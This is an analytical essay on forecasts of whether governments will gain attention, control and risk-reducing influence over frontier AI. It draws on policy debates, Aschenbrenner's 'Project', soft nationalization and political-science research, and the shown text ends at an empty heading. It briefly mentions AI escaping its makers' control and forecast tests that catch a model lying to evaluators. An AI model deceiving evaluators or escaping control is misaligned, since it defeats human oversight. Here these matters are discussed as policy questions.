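# Government attention, government control and risk reduction in forecasts of AI governance

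## What do people predict when they say governments will be central players in AI?

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company policies and informal pressures that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on it consists of forecasts about who will be in charge in a few years. Private companies, the leading ones American, currently train the most capable models and choose when to release them. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that these choices can be made by one person at the head of a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many forecasters expect this arrangement to end and often say that governments will become central players.

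*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, defines *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as broad cognitive ability at human level or above. *Superintelligence* usually means AI much smarter than any human. The research group Forethought notes in *Broad Timelines* that people use these terms differently, so two forecasters who both expect governments to step in "once AGI arrives" may have different events in mind.

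*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of a national or global disaster, up to human extinction. Most forecasters who worry about AI are thinking of the top of that range, where a system escapes its makers' control or helps somebody make a weapon able to kill millions. People who draft laws need a threshold they can enforce, and they may set it far lower. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) attacks a proposal by Anthropic that, as he reads it, would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

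### The exchange of December 2022

Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Campos and Ace (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, considered how people working on AI policy should spend their time if AGI arrived before 2030, and how if it came later. Siméon Campos supplied the ideas, and Amber Dawn Ace drafted the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with catastrophic risk publish. They put a 70% probability on national policy having no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. A strong measure would be something like a legal duty on companies to keep their best models cut off from outside networks during training. They doubted national policy mainly because legislators act once voters care, campaigners need years to make voters care, and seven years looked too short. They advised people who expected AGI soon to try to influence the companies directly.

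Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, objected in the comments. He agreed that a state-run programme like Apollo was unlikely before 2030, but said governments could also fund, regulate and direct the work of others, as he thought they had done with cyber weapons. Campos replied that only strong rules reduce the risk of extinction even a little, meaning rules that isolate models in training or force every developer to train and test in a prescribed way. He asked Belfield for an example of a softer rule that would still be useful.

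Belfield first made a broader claim, that if anyone came near advanced AI, governments "will be a central player in shaping its development and deployment". He thought it very unlikely that they would fail to notice such a technology, or that a company could train and deploy it without governments "regulating and directing it". He gave the example of the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would require providers of general-purpose systems to manage risks, document their models, keep records and arrange human oversight. He read it as requiring safety testing between training and release. He conceded that regulating training would be harder, but thought it plausible if training runs kept growing, since governments already regulate biological experiments. Campos replied that they disagreed because they meant different things by "regulating and directing it".

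Belfield's sentence can be read in three ways. It may be a claim about attention, that governments will devote time, speech, staff and money to AI. It may be a claim about control, that developers will act differently because of what governments choose. Or it may be a claim about risk reduction, that some named catastrophe will become less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. His remark that governments would notice is about attention, and "regulating and directing" is about control. The AI Act is decent evidence for the claim about control, since a binding rule can change what a company does. Belfield offered almost nothing on risk reduction, which was all Campos cared about, so they could both have been right.

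They did disagree about how attention affects control. In what Campos called a rough model of national governments, officials can act freely and ambitiously on subjects that the press and public ignore, but on subjects that many people care about, they do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interested parties. He expected AI to fall in the second group, so that more attention would bring weaker rules. He made a partial exception for the EU, which he thought was less exposed to voters' daily worries, but he doubted that its rules would do much about the worst risks from British and American companies. He offered no data for the model, and in his own essay he leans the other way, treating public support as what could make Washington act.

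Campos also said it would help settle the matter if a national government spent more than a billion dollars in a single year on a collaboration with a lab to speed up AGI research. Belfield thought meaningful public-private collaboration was more likely than not if AI came closer to substantial leaps, which he did not expect by 2030. Campos believed that state money would by default make dangerous systems arrive sooner, so the spending that would support Belfield's view of governments' role would, according to Campos, also raise the risk.

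*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four institutions much stronger than the AI Act: domestic rules tied to computing power, an international agency to monitor them, a treaty that would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation, and a joint project of the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs. Belfield does not predict that governments will adopt them.

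### A government project, or something looser

The boldest forecast of government control is in "The Project", a chapter of the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He leaves the legal form open, and says it could be a defence contract like Boeing's or a joint venture between the state, the AI companies and the cloud providers.

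He argues from two precedents. In late February 2020 hardly any American official took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The government's response to the atomic bomb was similar but slower. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the resulting committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full programme began only in December 1941. Both cases support the idea that a government can ignore a danger for a long time and then mobilize very fast.

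Neither government attention nor government control is evidence about safety. Aschenbrenner calls the Covid response late and crude, and the figure he gives for it is money spent, not lives saved. He writes that his main claim is descriptive, and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He argues that a state project would lower the risk because leaving AI to startups is worse. Startups, he says, have commercial reasons to race, their security is too poor to stop Chinese spies, and a military technology should not be left under the command of a chief executive. He says he is not confident that the government would handle the task competently.

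He also picked two cases in which the government did mobilize, which creates a selection problem. Maxwell Tabarrok's *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) discusses cases in which it did not. Tabarrok grants that investment in AI will grow enormously and produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he observes that the same could have been said of electricity, steel, explosives and computing. Armies depend on all of them, yet the American government remained a customer and kept secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees nearly the whole production chain.

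Aschenbrenner and Tabarrok disagree about whether AGI will resemble a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it exists, or an industrial input that becomes one only after somebody combines it with other tools and secret knowledge. Tabarrok argues for the second using Aschenbrenner's own figures, in which GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on a software engineering test by itself and 14–23% inside an agent that another company had built around it. A reader replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point: a training cluster costing something like $100 billion, whose product a spy could copy. This is a fair reply and supports Aschenbrenner on why a government would guard the models, but guarding them involves much less control than running the project. Tabarrok is sure that governments will be extremely interested in AI, and disputes only how much control will follow from that attention.

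Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, judged in March 2026 that the government's response was running behind the forecast. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, found in June that national-security involvement was growing but that no project existed, and graded the prediction open. Both relied heavily on Claude for evidence, so their assessments are only a rough guide. Official rhetoric has moved further towards the forecast than official action has. Gibbons recalls that a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which had no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026)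 in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, note that it has 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what the federal role should be.

In a 2024 essay, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that full nationalization was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. They noted that the parent companies of several frontier labs were worth more than a trillion dollars each and the chip maker Nvidia about three trillion, and that American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI. They instead predicted "soft nationalization", in which the US government gradually gains influence over the companies and turns to full public ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of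 levers it could use, including oversight of daily operations, limits on training, vetting of customers and staff, security requirements and government shareholdings.

Cheng and Katzke's best evidence is the controls that the United States had already imposed on exports of advanced chips to China from 2022. These show that the government is willing to constrain a valuable industry for national security. Without an agreement that includes China, they therefore expect Washington to avoid anything that slows American research. They forecast government control that mostly serves competition, and illustrate their theory with three invented scenarios. In one, foreign governments lure away top researchers. In another, the United States integrates its labs with the military to catch up with Chinese drones. Only the third, set in 2035, has the government seize a company because its technology could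 kill on a vast scale.

One reader objected that the US government would overcome the legal and financial obstacles if it became very concerned about superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke's side answered that owning AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, mainly over uses that involve national security.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks control could come even more quietly. In March 2025 he imagined a couple of officials visiting each leading lab to say that their superiors would like to follow its progress. They would probably mention the possible legal consequences of refusing, since existing laws on exporting military technology are broad. In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist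 Tyler Cowen described something similar as already happening. He wrote that the big AI companies keep national-security officials informed of their progress, and he called the result "off the books" soft regulation. Keeping officials informed is a form of government attention, and whether it also amounts to control depends on what a company would do if officials objected.

Herd's central prediction is that governments will probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from getting it. He cites nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography as precedents. By his account, the American government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missiles moderately, but failed to control cryptography. All three technologies had the state's full attention, yet its record of controlling them was mixed. Herd does not take a side on whether government control of AGI would reduce risk. Fewer projects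 would mean fewer chances of an accident or deliberate misuse, but government control could also set off a race between states and put enormous power in a few dangerous hands. He concludes that nobody knows whether governments will act in time to limit the number of AGI projects, or whether it would be good if they did.

By 2026 the same question had become a political dispute. Ackerman wants the government to take over the companies. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants it to stay out, and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control. Both are arguing about what governments should do, though their arguments are easy to mistake for forecasts.

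### Regulation by default

Matthew Barnett made a broader prediction in late 2023. He expected governments to adopt wide-ranging safety rules as powerful AI systems spread, and to tighten them as public fear grew. He complained that stories about AI disaster usually assume an "inattentive humanity" that ignores the warnings. His evidence all came from 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held a safety summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading scientists signed a statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still nearly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He thought the timing showed that advances in language models had caused the reaction more than any campaign by people worried about extinction, so he expected further advances to cause more of it.

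Barnett's forecast has held up very well on government attention. The evidence for government control was always thinner, because everything on Barnett's list except the executive order was talk. In March 2026, as Cowen noted, Congress had still passed no explicit regulation of the large general-purpose models, and an executive order from President Trump had limited what the states could do. Campos expected loud concern and weak national rules, which fits the American record to that date better than Barnett's forecast does, though that forecast runs until 2035.

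He granted that the world might take aggressive action on AI safety and barely change the probability of extinction, because governments had designed the measures badly. As a warning, he cited the American copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even where nobody infringed a copyright. Some critics say the law also discouraged research on cryptography. He was optimistic because he thought people plan ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and people naturally care about not being killed. These are reasons to expect an effort, but they don't show whether it would work.

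Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models, such as placing a model in a simulation or having a second AI system check its answers for lies. He made no strong claim that any of these tests would be foolproof.

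## How do attention, control and risk reduction differ, and how can each be measured?

Barnett's forecast of compulsory deception tests could come true in full without anyone learning whether the tests made a disaster less likely. The chance of a disaster and the amount of time officials spend on AI are separate quantities, and each needs its own evidence.

### Definitions

*State attention* is the share of a government's limited agenda that goes to an issue. A raw count can mislead. If a parliament holds 12 hearings on AI out of 400 in one year and 18 out of 900 in the next, it has held more hearings on AI, but AI's share has fallen from 3% to 2%. A government can also talk about an issue constantly and spend nothing on it, so it is better to report speech, staff and money separately than to combine them in one index.

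*State control* is a government's ability to change an outcome in the direction it chose, compared with what would have happened otherwise. This comparison comes from political science. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl writes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes Dahl alongside the sociologist Max Weber, whose definition includes intention. Weber defined power as the chance that people realize their own will even when others resist.

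Control over a single decision can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

control = P(outcome the government wants, if it acts) − P(the same outcome, if it does not act)

If a company would delay a risky product 20% of the time when left alone and 90% of the time when officials demanded it, the officials' control over the delay is 70 percentage points. If the company had already decided to wait, their control is zero, however stern the order. A rule that drives a company abroad has a large effect, but that effect does not count as control if the government wanted the company to stay.

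*Risk reduction* is also a difference between two probabilities:

risk reduction = P(catastrophe without the action) − P(catastrophe with the action)

Both probabilities must refer to the same named catastrophe over the same period. The formula compares two possible futures, not two dates. If the risk from some technology climbs from 1% to 5% while a safety rule is in force, but would have reached 8% without it, the rule has cut the risk by three percentage points. Where an action changes how bad a catastrophe would be, as a flood warning does, each probability must be multiplied by the expected harm. The catastrophe must be named because one action can lower one risk and raise another. Herd worried that government control of AGI might do this, since fewer projects might mean fewer accidents but a more dangerous race between states.

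*State involvement* is a looser term for any government action on an issue, whatever its effect. Subsidies, purchases, rules and shareholdings all count.

### What kind of power, and how much

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann's illustration is the Red Queen, who, like many ancient emperors, can have anyone at hand beheaded but has trouble reaching people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are close to the reverse. They can tax income at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day, but their leaders cannot openly seize an opponent's property without people calling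 it a coup.

Mann combined the two kinds of power into four ideal types of state. A feudal state is weak on both, and an authoritarian state is strong on both. An imperial state has despotic power but little reach. A bureaucratic state has great reach but little despotic power, and Mann put capitalist democracies in this group. Groups outside such a state largely set its goals, which the state then enforces. He thought these states were strong against individuals but weak against dominant groups.

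On Mann's account, the enormous size of the US government's bureaucracy does not show that officials can impose their own preferences on AI companies that are among the richest in the world. The bureaucracy might be enforcing the companies' preferences instead. The extreme case is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Measuring control therefore requires finding out what the government wanted before the outcome was known. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on Mann's two concepts, argues that states can come to use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though this power also gives firms ways to contest the state's projects. Both of Aschenbrenner's precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb, come from emergencies, when a shift towards despotic power is most likely.

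Francis Fukuyama's work on state-building, including *The Imperative of State-Building* (2004), separates a state's scope (the number of functions it takes on) from its strength (how well it can plan and carry out policy). A legislature can widen scope quickly by passing a law on AI, but strength grows more slowly because it depends on things like whether officials understand the subject. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) suggested measuring capacity through officials' education and professional standards, and through how much tax a state can collect. He warned that actual tax rates understate what a state could raise, as the United States showed by raising far more in the two world wars. He also noted that capacity varies within a government, so a national average would hide Brazil's "islands of excellence". Similarly, an agency that regulates AI may have large unused powers, and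 the competence of the particular office in charge matters more than the government's average.

Ownership is a poor measure of control, as Cheng's side told its critic. If Washington already had the control it wanted over cybersecurity, weapons development and keeping technology from China, Cheng found it unclear whether owning shares in the labs would add enough to justify the legal and political trouble of acquiring them.

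A government can also own a firm without controlling it. The legal scholar Scott observes in *Regulating Everything* that many firms failed badly to secure even their own private ends in the 2008 financial crisis, which he takes as a sign that the firms and their regulators lacked understanding more than control. A state that had bought those firms beforehand would have gained their authority but also their lack of understanding. European telecoms law deliberately separates the roles of owner and regulator. While the Irish government still had a financial stake in the country's dominant operator, EU rules required a regulator independent of the sponsoring ministry. It therefore makes sense to define a state-led AI project by whether the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, not by who holds the shares.

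### The parts of a control system

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, describes control in more practical terms, as gathering information, setting standards and modifying behaviour. The book looks for these three components in nine British regimes for managing risk, a regime being all the rules, organizations and habits that bear on one danger. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), the nine included regimes for dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes and workplaces, benzene, pesticide residues, local roads and the release of convicted paedophiles. An earlier paper by Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (1999), called the components the detector, director and effector parts of a regime.

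The idea comes from biology and from cybernetics, the science of control systems. In home heating, for example, someone sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room against it, and a boiler closes the gap. If any of the three is missing, the room's temperature drifts, however good the other two are. Barnett's deception tests play the role of the thermometer. They give a government control over dangerous models only if someone has also decided which result counts as a failure and someone can stop a model that fails.

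According to Scott, one body seldom has all three powers of control. Often, legislatures or ministers write the rules, agencies monitor compliance, and only a court can impose a formal penalty. The United States is unusual in routinely giving all three powers to independent agencies. Scott concludes that regulators commonly have too little power to achieve the results people expect of them. He also says that creating an agency is a cheap way for a government short of money to show commitment. By his figures, the number of Irish bodies whose main job was regulation rose from 47 in the 1980s to 83 by 2012. This growth is good evidence of attention, but it is weak evidence of control without knowing which of the three powers each body has.

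### Results are not a measure of control

Fukuyama argues against judging a government's control by results such as better schooling. Health and education depend on society as well as on public action, and an American study of the 1960s found that pupils' results depended much more on family and friends than on what the public sector put in. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can get unequal results because one society is better organized to resist. Results are also hard to measure, and some can be achieved by immoral means. For example, a police state may cut street crime by torturing suspects.

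He wanted to measure the quality of governments. Someone worried about a catastrophe cares most about results, so for them his objection justifies measuring control and risk separately, but not ignoring risk.

Policy scholars draw the same distinction between *outputs* and *outcomes*. Laws, regulations and inspections are outputs, and the state of the world afterwards is the outcome. (Fukuyama uses the term differently and calls literacy and health "outputs".) Birkland, who writes on the policy process, notes that outputs are easy to understand and outcomes much harder to measure, which may be why so many discussions of government action cover the law but not its effects.

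Air pollution is a good test of how closely control and risk reduction are linked, because countries keep long records of both clean air rules and emissions. In *Regulatory policy outputs and impacts*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2012) compared changes in the two across 24 democracies from 1976 to 2003 and found no unconditional association. In *Instrument choice, implementation structures, and the effectiveness of environmental policies*, Steinebach (2020) studied four pollutants from traffic and industrial combustion in 14 rich countries from 1990 to 2014. Direct commands to polluters were associated with lower emissions only where well-equipped and well-designed authorities enforced them. Taxes, tradable permits and information schemes had no significant association with emissions, however governments ran them. These statistical associations across countries and years cannot establish causation,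 but they do show that a count of new rules would have been a poor predictor of cleaner air.

### Indicators

| Quantity | Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hearings | Share of all hearings that concern the issue | A hearing commits nobody to act |
| Attention | Bills | Bills introduced and bills passed, in separate columns | Legislators introduce some bills only to make a point |
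| Attention | Budgets | Money spent and staff in post | Spending to promote an industry can look like spending to oversee it |
| Control | Binding powers | What officials may order, and the penalty for refusing | Officials may never use the power |
| Control | Compliance | Behaviour after a rule, against the best estimate of behaviour without it | Firms may have planned the change anyway |
| Control | Decisions reversed | Products or projects that officials stopped or altered over a company's objection | Firms may give way before anyone asks |
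| Risk | Incident rates | Harm per unit of activity | Catastrophes are too rare to count |
| Risk | Near misses | Failures that one more fault would have turned into a disaster | Better reporting raises the count |
| Risk | Test results | How often a safeguard fails under deliberate stress | Tests may not resemble real use |
| Risk | Safety margins | Distance between normal operation and the point of failure | Nobody may know where the point of failure lies |

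Counting articles measures how much attention an issue gets, but not what people want done about it. Lodge (2011), in *Risk, Regulation and Crisis*, collected the regulatory demands that newspapers printed during food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States, and sorted them by type of remedy. Most demands in all three countries were for tighter control from above, but the governments' responses varied. A forecaster who counted articles would have learned that food safety was on the agenda, but little about what each government would do.

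Indicators of control are the hardest to interpret, because a power can work without visibly being used. Scott reports that regulators in many countries use formal sanctions sparingly, educating and warning first and holding heavy penalties in reserve. A year without prosecutions could mean that companies obey because they fear the penalty, or that they ignore the agency because they don't. Distinguishing the two requires collecting cases where the company and the officials are known to have wanted different things.

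Paperwork is another weak indicator of risk reduction. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how British police, probation and welfare services responded when a new law required the police to record the whereabouts of child sex offenders. The services adopted written checklists for assessing each offender. The official purpose was to improve decisions, but many interviewees said the checklists also protected officials from blame if a registered offender reoffended. Completed checklists are therefore evidence that staff followed the procedure, but records of offences are needed to judge whether children were safer.

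For catastrophes, there is no record of harm from which to measure risk reduction. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of thirty years without a disaster would be about 74% without the rule and about 86% with it. Thirty such years would therefore be hardly any evidence that the rule worked, even though it halved the risk. People who study rare disasters rely instead on near misses, tests and safety margins, which are only as reliable as the theory that connects them to the disaster.

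### Every combination is possible

Attention, control and risk reduction can each occur without the others, which gives eight possible combinations. In the table, "low" includes zero, and "no" in the risk column means that risk rises or stays the same.

| Attention | Control | Does the risk fall? | Invented everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Inspectors campaign for guards on saws and enforce the rule, and fewer workers lose fingers |
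| High | High | No | Every owner of a listed breed obeys a new muzzle law, but other breeds do the biting |
| High | Low | Yes | A council argues for years about a deadly junction and does nothing, then a factory closes and the lorries stop coming |
| High | Low | No | Ministers denounce speeding, nobody enforces the limit, and drivers carry on |
| Low | High | Yes | An old wiring rule that no politician mentions keeps electricians fitting fuses, and fewer houses burn |
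| Low | High | No | Restaurants dutifully file a hygiene form that nobody has read for years |
| Low | Low | Yes | A carmaker fits better brakes to outsell a rival |
| Low | Low | No | A loose stair carpet in a private house stays loose |

In the fuse example, attention is a poor sign of control. A mature safety regime may get very little political time because it works, so falling attention is sometimes good news. At the junction, the council was busy and the crashes stopped, but the council had no part in stopping them and could not rightly take credit.

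In the carmaker's case, the risk falls without state involvement. The formula for risk reduction still applies, with the new brakes as the action. Forecasts about AI need to account for this possibility. If companies make their models safer for commercial reasons, the risk may fall during heavy regulation without regulation having caused it.

### Governments go where the danger is

The last difficulty is that governments do not choose at random where to step in. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, has run a programme that selects the most hazardous workplaces for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, these have injury rates two to four times the national average. A simple comparison with other workplaces could therefore make inspections appear to cause injuries, when inspectors were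 sent to these workplaces because they were already dangerous.

To measure the effect of inspections, a researcher needs workplaces that inspectors chose at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress. If a 9% cut also held for a workplace with three times the average injury rate, its rate would still be 2.73 times the average after the inspection, so a simple comparison with the average workplace would make a helpful inspection look harmful.

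Statisticians call this *confounding*: a hidden factor, here the danger that already existed, drives both the involvement and the harm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. P(catastrophe | involvement) is how often catastrophes happen in the cases where governments chose to step in. P(catastrophe | do(involvement)) is how often they would happen if somebody made governments step in regardless of the danger. If the level of danger, *d*, is the only confounder, the two differ in a single term:

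P(catastrophe | involvement) = Σ P(catastrophe | involvement, *d*) × P(*d* | involvement)

P(catastrophe | do(involvement)) = Σ P(catastrophe | involvement, *d*) × P(*d*)

Both sums cover every level of danger. The first takes its weights from the cases that governments got involved in, which are mostly the dangerous ones, and the second from all cases.

A hypothetical example shows how government involvement can reduce risk yet appear to increase it. Suppose that 100 technologies are dangerous, each with a 20% chance of disaster, that 900 are fairly safe, each with a 1% chance, and that involvement always halves the chance. If governments stepped in on all 1,000, disaster would strike 1.45% of them, against 2.9% if governments stayed out entirely. Now suppose that governments step in on 90 of the dangerous technologies and 90 of the safe ones. Disaster then strikes 5.3% of the technologies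 with involvement and 1.2% of those without it, so an observer comparing the two rates would think that involvement roughly quadruples the risk.

A researcher who adjusts for danger would also have to adjust for public opinion and interest groups, which appear to influence regulation too. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, tested whether the British state did only the minimum needed where markets and lawsuits could not handle a risk. Of four regimes, only the one for dangerous dogs came close to fitting. The others had more regulation than expected in some respects and less in others, and both public opinion and well-organized interest groups appeared to have shaped them.

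A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect of government action. Governments often act just after an unusually bad year, and more ordinary years tend to follow with or without new laws.

Nobody can randomly assign frontier AI companies to government control, and there are no past AI catastrophes to compare. A forecaster could reasonably think catastrophe is more likely in worlds where the US government seizes an AI company, as in Cheng and Katzke's 2035 scenario, than in worlds where it doesn't. The same forecaster could still think that seizing the company makes everyone safer once the dangerous technology exists.

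## When does government attention turn into control?

After a government notices a danger, it has to take several more steps before anyone behaves differently. The steps below are in their typical order, though officials sometimes skip one or return to an earlier one.

| Step | What has to happen | What commonly stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials with the power to act take up the issue | Another issue displaces it |
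| Decision | Enough of them agree on one remedy | Nobody has a workable proposal ready, or one party gains by blocking it |
| Legal power | A law or order allows somebody to compel the companies | The text postpones the hard choices, or a court strikes it down |
| Staff and expertise | An agency hires people who understand the subject | The budget is small and the experts work for the industry |
| Information | The agency learns what the companies are doing | The companies hold the records and choose what to show |
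| Enforcement | Somebody penalizes those who refuse | Political leaders delay, or the penalty is too small to matter |
| Behaviour | Companies act differently from how they would have acted | They comply on paper or move elsewhere |

*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) uses "implementation" only for what happens after a legislature has passed a law and committed the money. The last four rows belong to that stage.

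### How issues reach the agenda

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve it. People gradually realize that a real solution would cost a great deal and take something away from millions who benefit from the way things are. Some get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. After that, interest in the old issue revives only occasionally.

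Downs thought the issue-attention cycle mostly affected problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and soon stop being exciting. AI partly fits this description, because a great many people use the models or profit from them and would lose something under strict rules. But a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to keep the public interested, so if anything interest should fade sooner.

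Downs's theory is less gloomy than it sounds, because he held that the agencies and programmes governments create during the excitement usually survive it. He offered no data for this, but Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. In seven of twelve areas, this activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked a decade later. Peters and Hogwood warn that a reorganization can leave policy unchanged. Decades are also a coarse unit. Still, a forecaster who sees a surge of interest in AI can reasonably expect some new offices to outlast it, whatever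 powers those offices have.

An issue on the agenda also needs a remedy. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three things develop more or less independently: officials' awareness of problems, experts' stock of proposals, and politics (elections, lobbying and the public mood). Even a newly appointed judge can shift the politics, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. Change becomes possible when the three come together in a brief "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them, and that attention often moves on too fast for officials to develop a solution from scratch, so someone must have prepared one in advance. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a window can also close because the problem has "been seemingly fixed". A weak measure that appears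 to solve the problem can therefore prevent a stronger one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, studied policy over decades and found long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. In a stable period, an agency, a few legislators and an industry run a subject among themselves and answer small complaints with small adjustments. A burst begins when outsiders persuade others to see the subject differently and take it to new places, such as the courts or a rival committee. Each success attracts more participants. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the stable periods as negative feedback and the bursts as positive feedback. Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is American civil nuclear power, which its promoters controlled almost alone in the 1950s, until critics recast it as a danger.

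If they are right, rules on AI are unlikely to tighten smoothly as fear grows, which is roughly what Barnett expected. The rules would barely change for years, then change a great deal at once. A forecaster would underestimate future government action after quiet years and overestimate it after a year of frantic lawmaking.

### Do quiet subjects get stronger laws?

Campos's rough model predicts bold laws on subjects that get little public attention and the smallest acceptable measures on subjects that get a lot. He mentioned "Secret Congress", an idea set out in Slow Boring's 2021 essay *The rise and importance of Secret Congress*.

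The argument is that American voters judge presidents by their well-known victories, so members of the other party lose by helping to pass a well-known bill. They can compromise on an obscure bill without giving the president a win. Slow Boring lists laws that passed this way, including a rewrite of federal school policy, $305 billion for infrastructure, a crackdown on anonymous shell companies and $35 billion for clean-energy research. Well-known bills on gun sales and immigration failed. Many quiet measures pass as additions to the large bills that fund the government, where ordinary members of both parties can insert them with little formal process.

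Statistical evidence suggests the same. Michelle Wolfe studied how long bills took to become law in the Congress of 2005–06 and found that they moved more slowly as media coverage increased, although the effect faded over time for the most heavily covered bills. She studied only bills that passed, so her results cannot show whether coverage stops bills from passing. *Braking for immigrants?* (2025), a thesis on immigration bills, found that heavy coverage could stop them in the early stages. The Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* summarizes two explanations. Mary Layton Atkinson finds that stories about conflict make voters think Congress is dysfunctional, which makes them less supportive of change. John Lovett finds that coverage draws in backbenchers, who make a bill harder for the leaders to manage.

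Cause and effect may run the other way, however. Some bills may pass quietly because nobody objects to them, and journalists may ignore them for the same reason. Brown Political Review's *The allure of hidden bipartisanship* raises this doubt and notes that the 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite heavy coverage.

This research is also about whether and how fast bills pass, whereas Campos made a claim about how strong they are. The nearest test of that claim is Lavertu (2013), *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, which measured the share of provisions that gave the executive branch power to make policy in each of 247 major American laws from 1947 to 1992. It measured public attention by how many people told the polling company Gallup that an issue was the country's most important problem. On subjects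 that usually got almost no mentions, 36% of provisions delegated power, compared with 25% on other subjects. The average was 7% for laws on the general economy, 47% for the environment, and 42% for space, science, technology and communications, though that last figure is based on six laws. The published version, Lavertu (2015), *For fear of popular politics?*, puts the gap between the low-attention subjects and the others at 48% by one calculation.

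This supports Campos less than it seems to, because the gap came almost entirely from lasting differences between subjects. Once Lavertu controlled for how much attention a subject usually got, the attention it got around the time of the law made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a sudden rise in concern about AI would not make Congress give agencies less power. Less delegation also doesn't necessarily mean weaker control, since a long, exact law on a subject that gets a lot of attention may bind a company more tightly than a vague grant of authority.

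Lavertu speculates that organized interests prefer vague laws on quiet subjects because they expect to influence the agency once nobody is watching. Legislators may have reason to go along with them. According to *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024), representatives depend on voters, who judge them by what they perceive, and on campaign money, which comes largely from interest groups. Siding with donors loses few votes when voters have never heard of the bill. An ambitious law on a quiet subject could therefore be designed to benefit the industry, a possibility that Campos's model leaves out.

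### Laws passed after disasters

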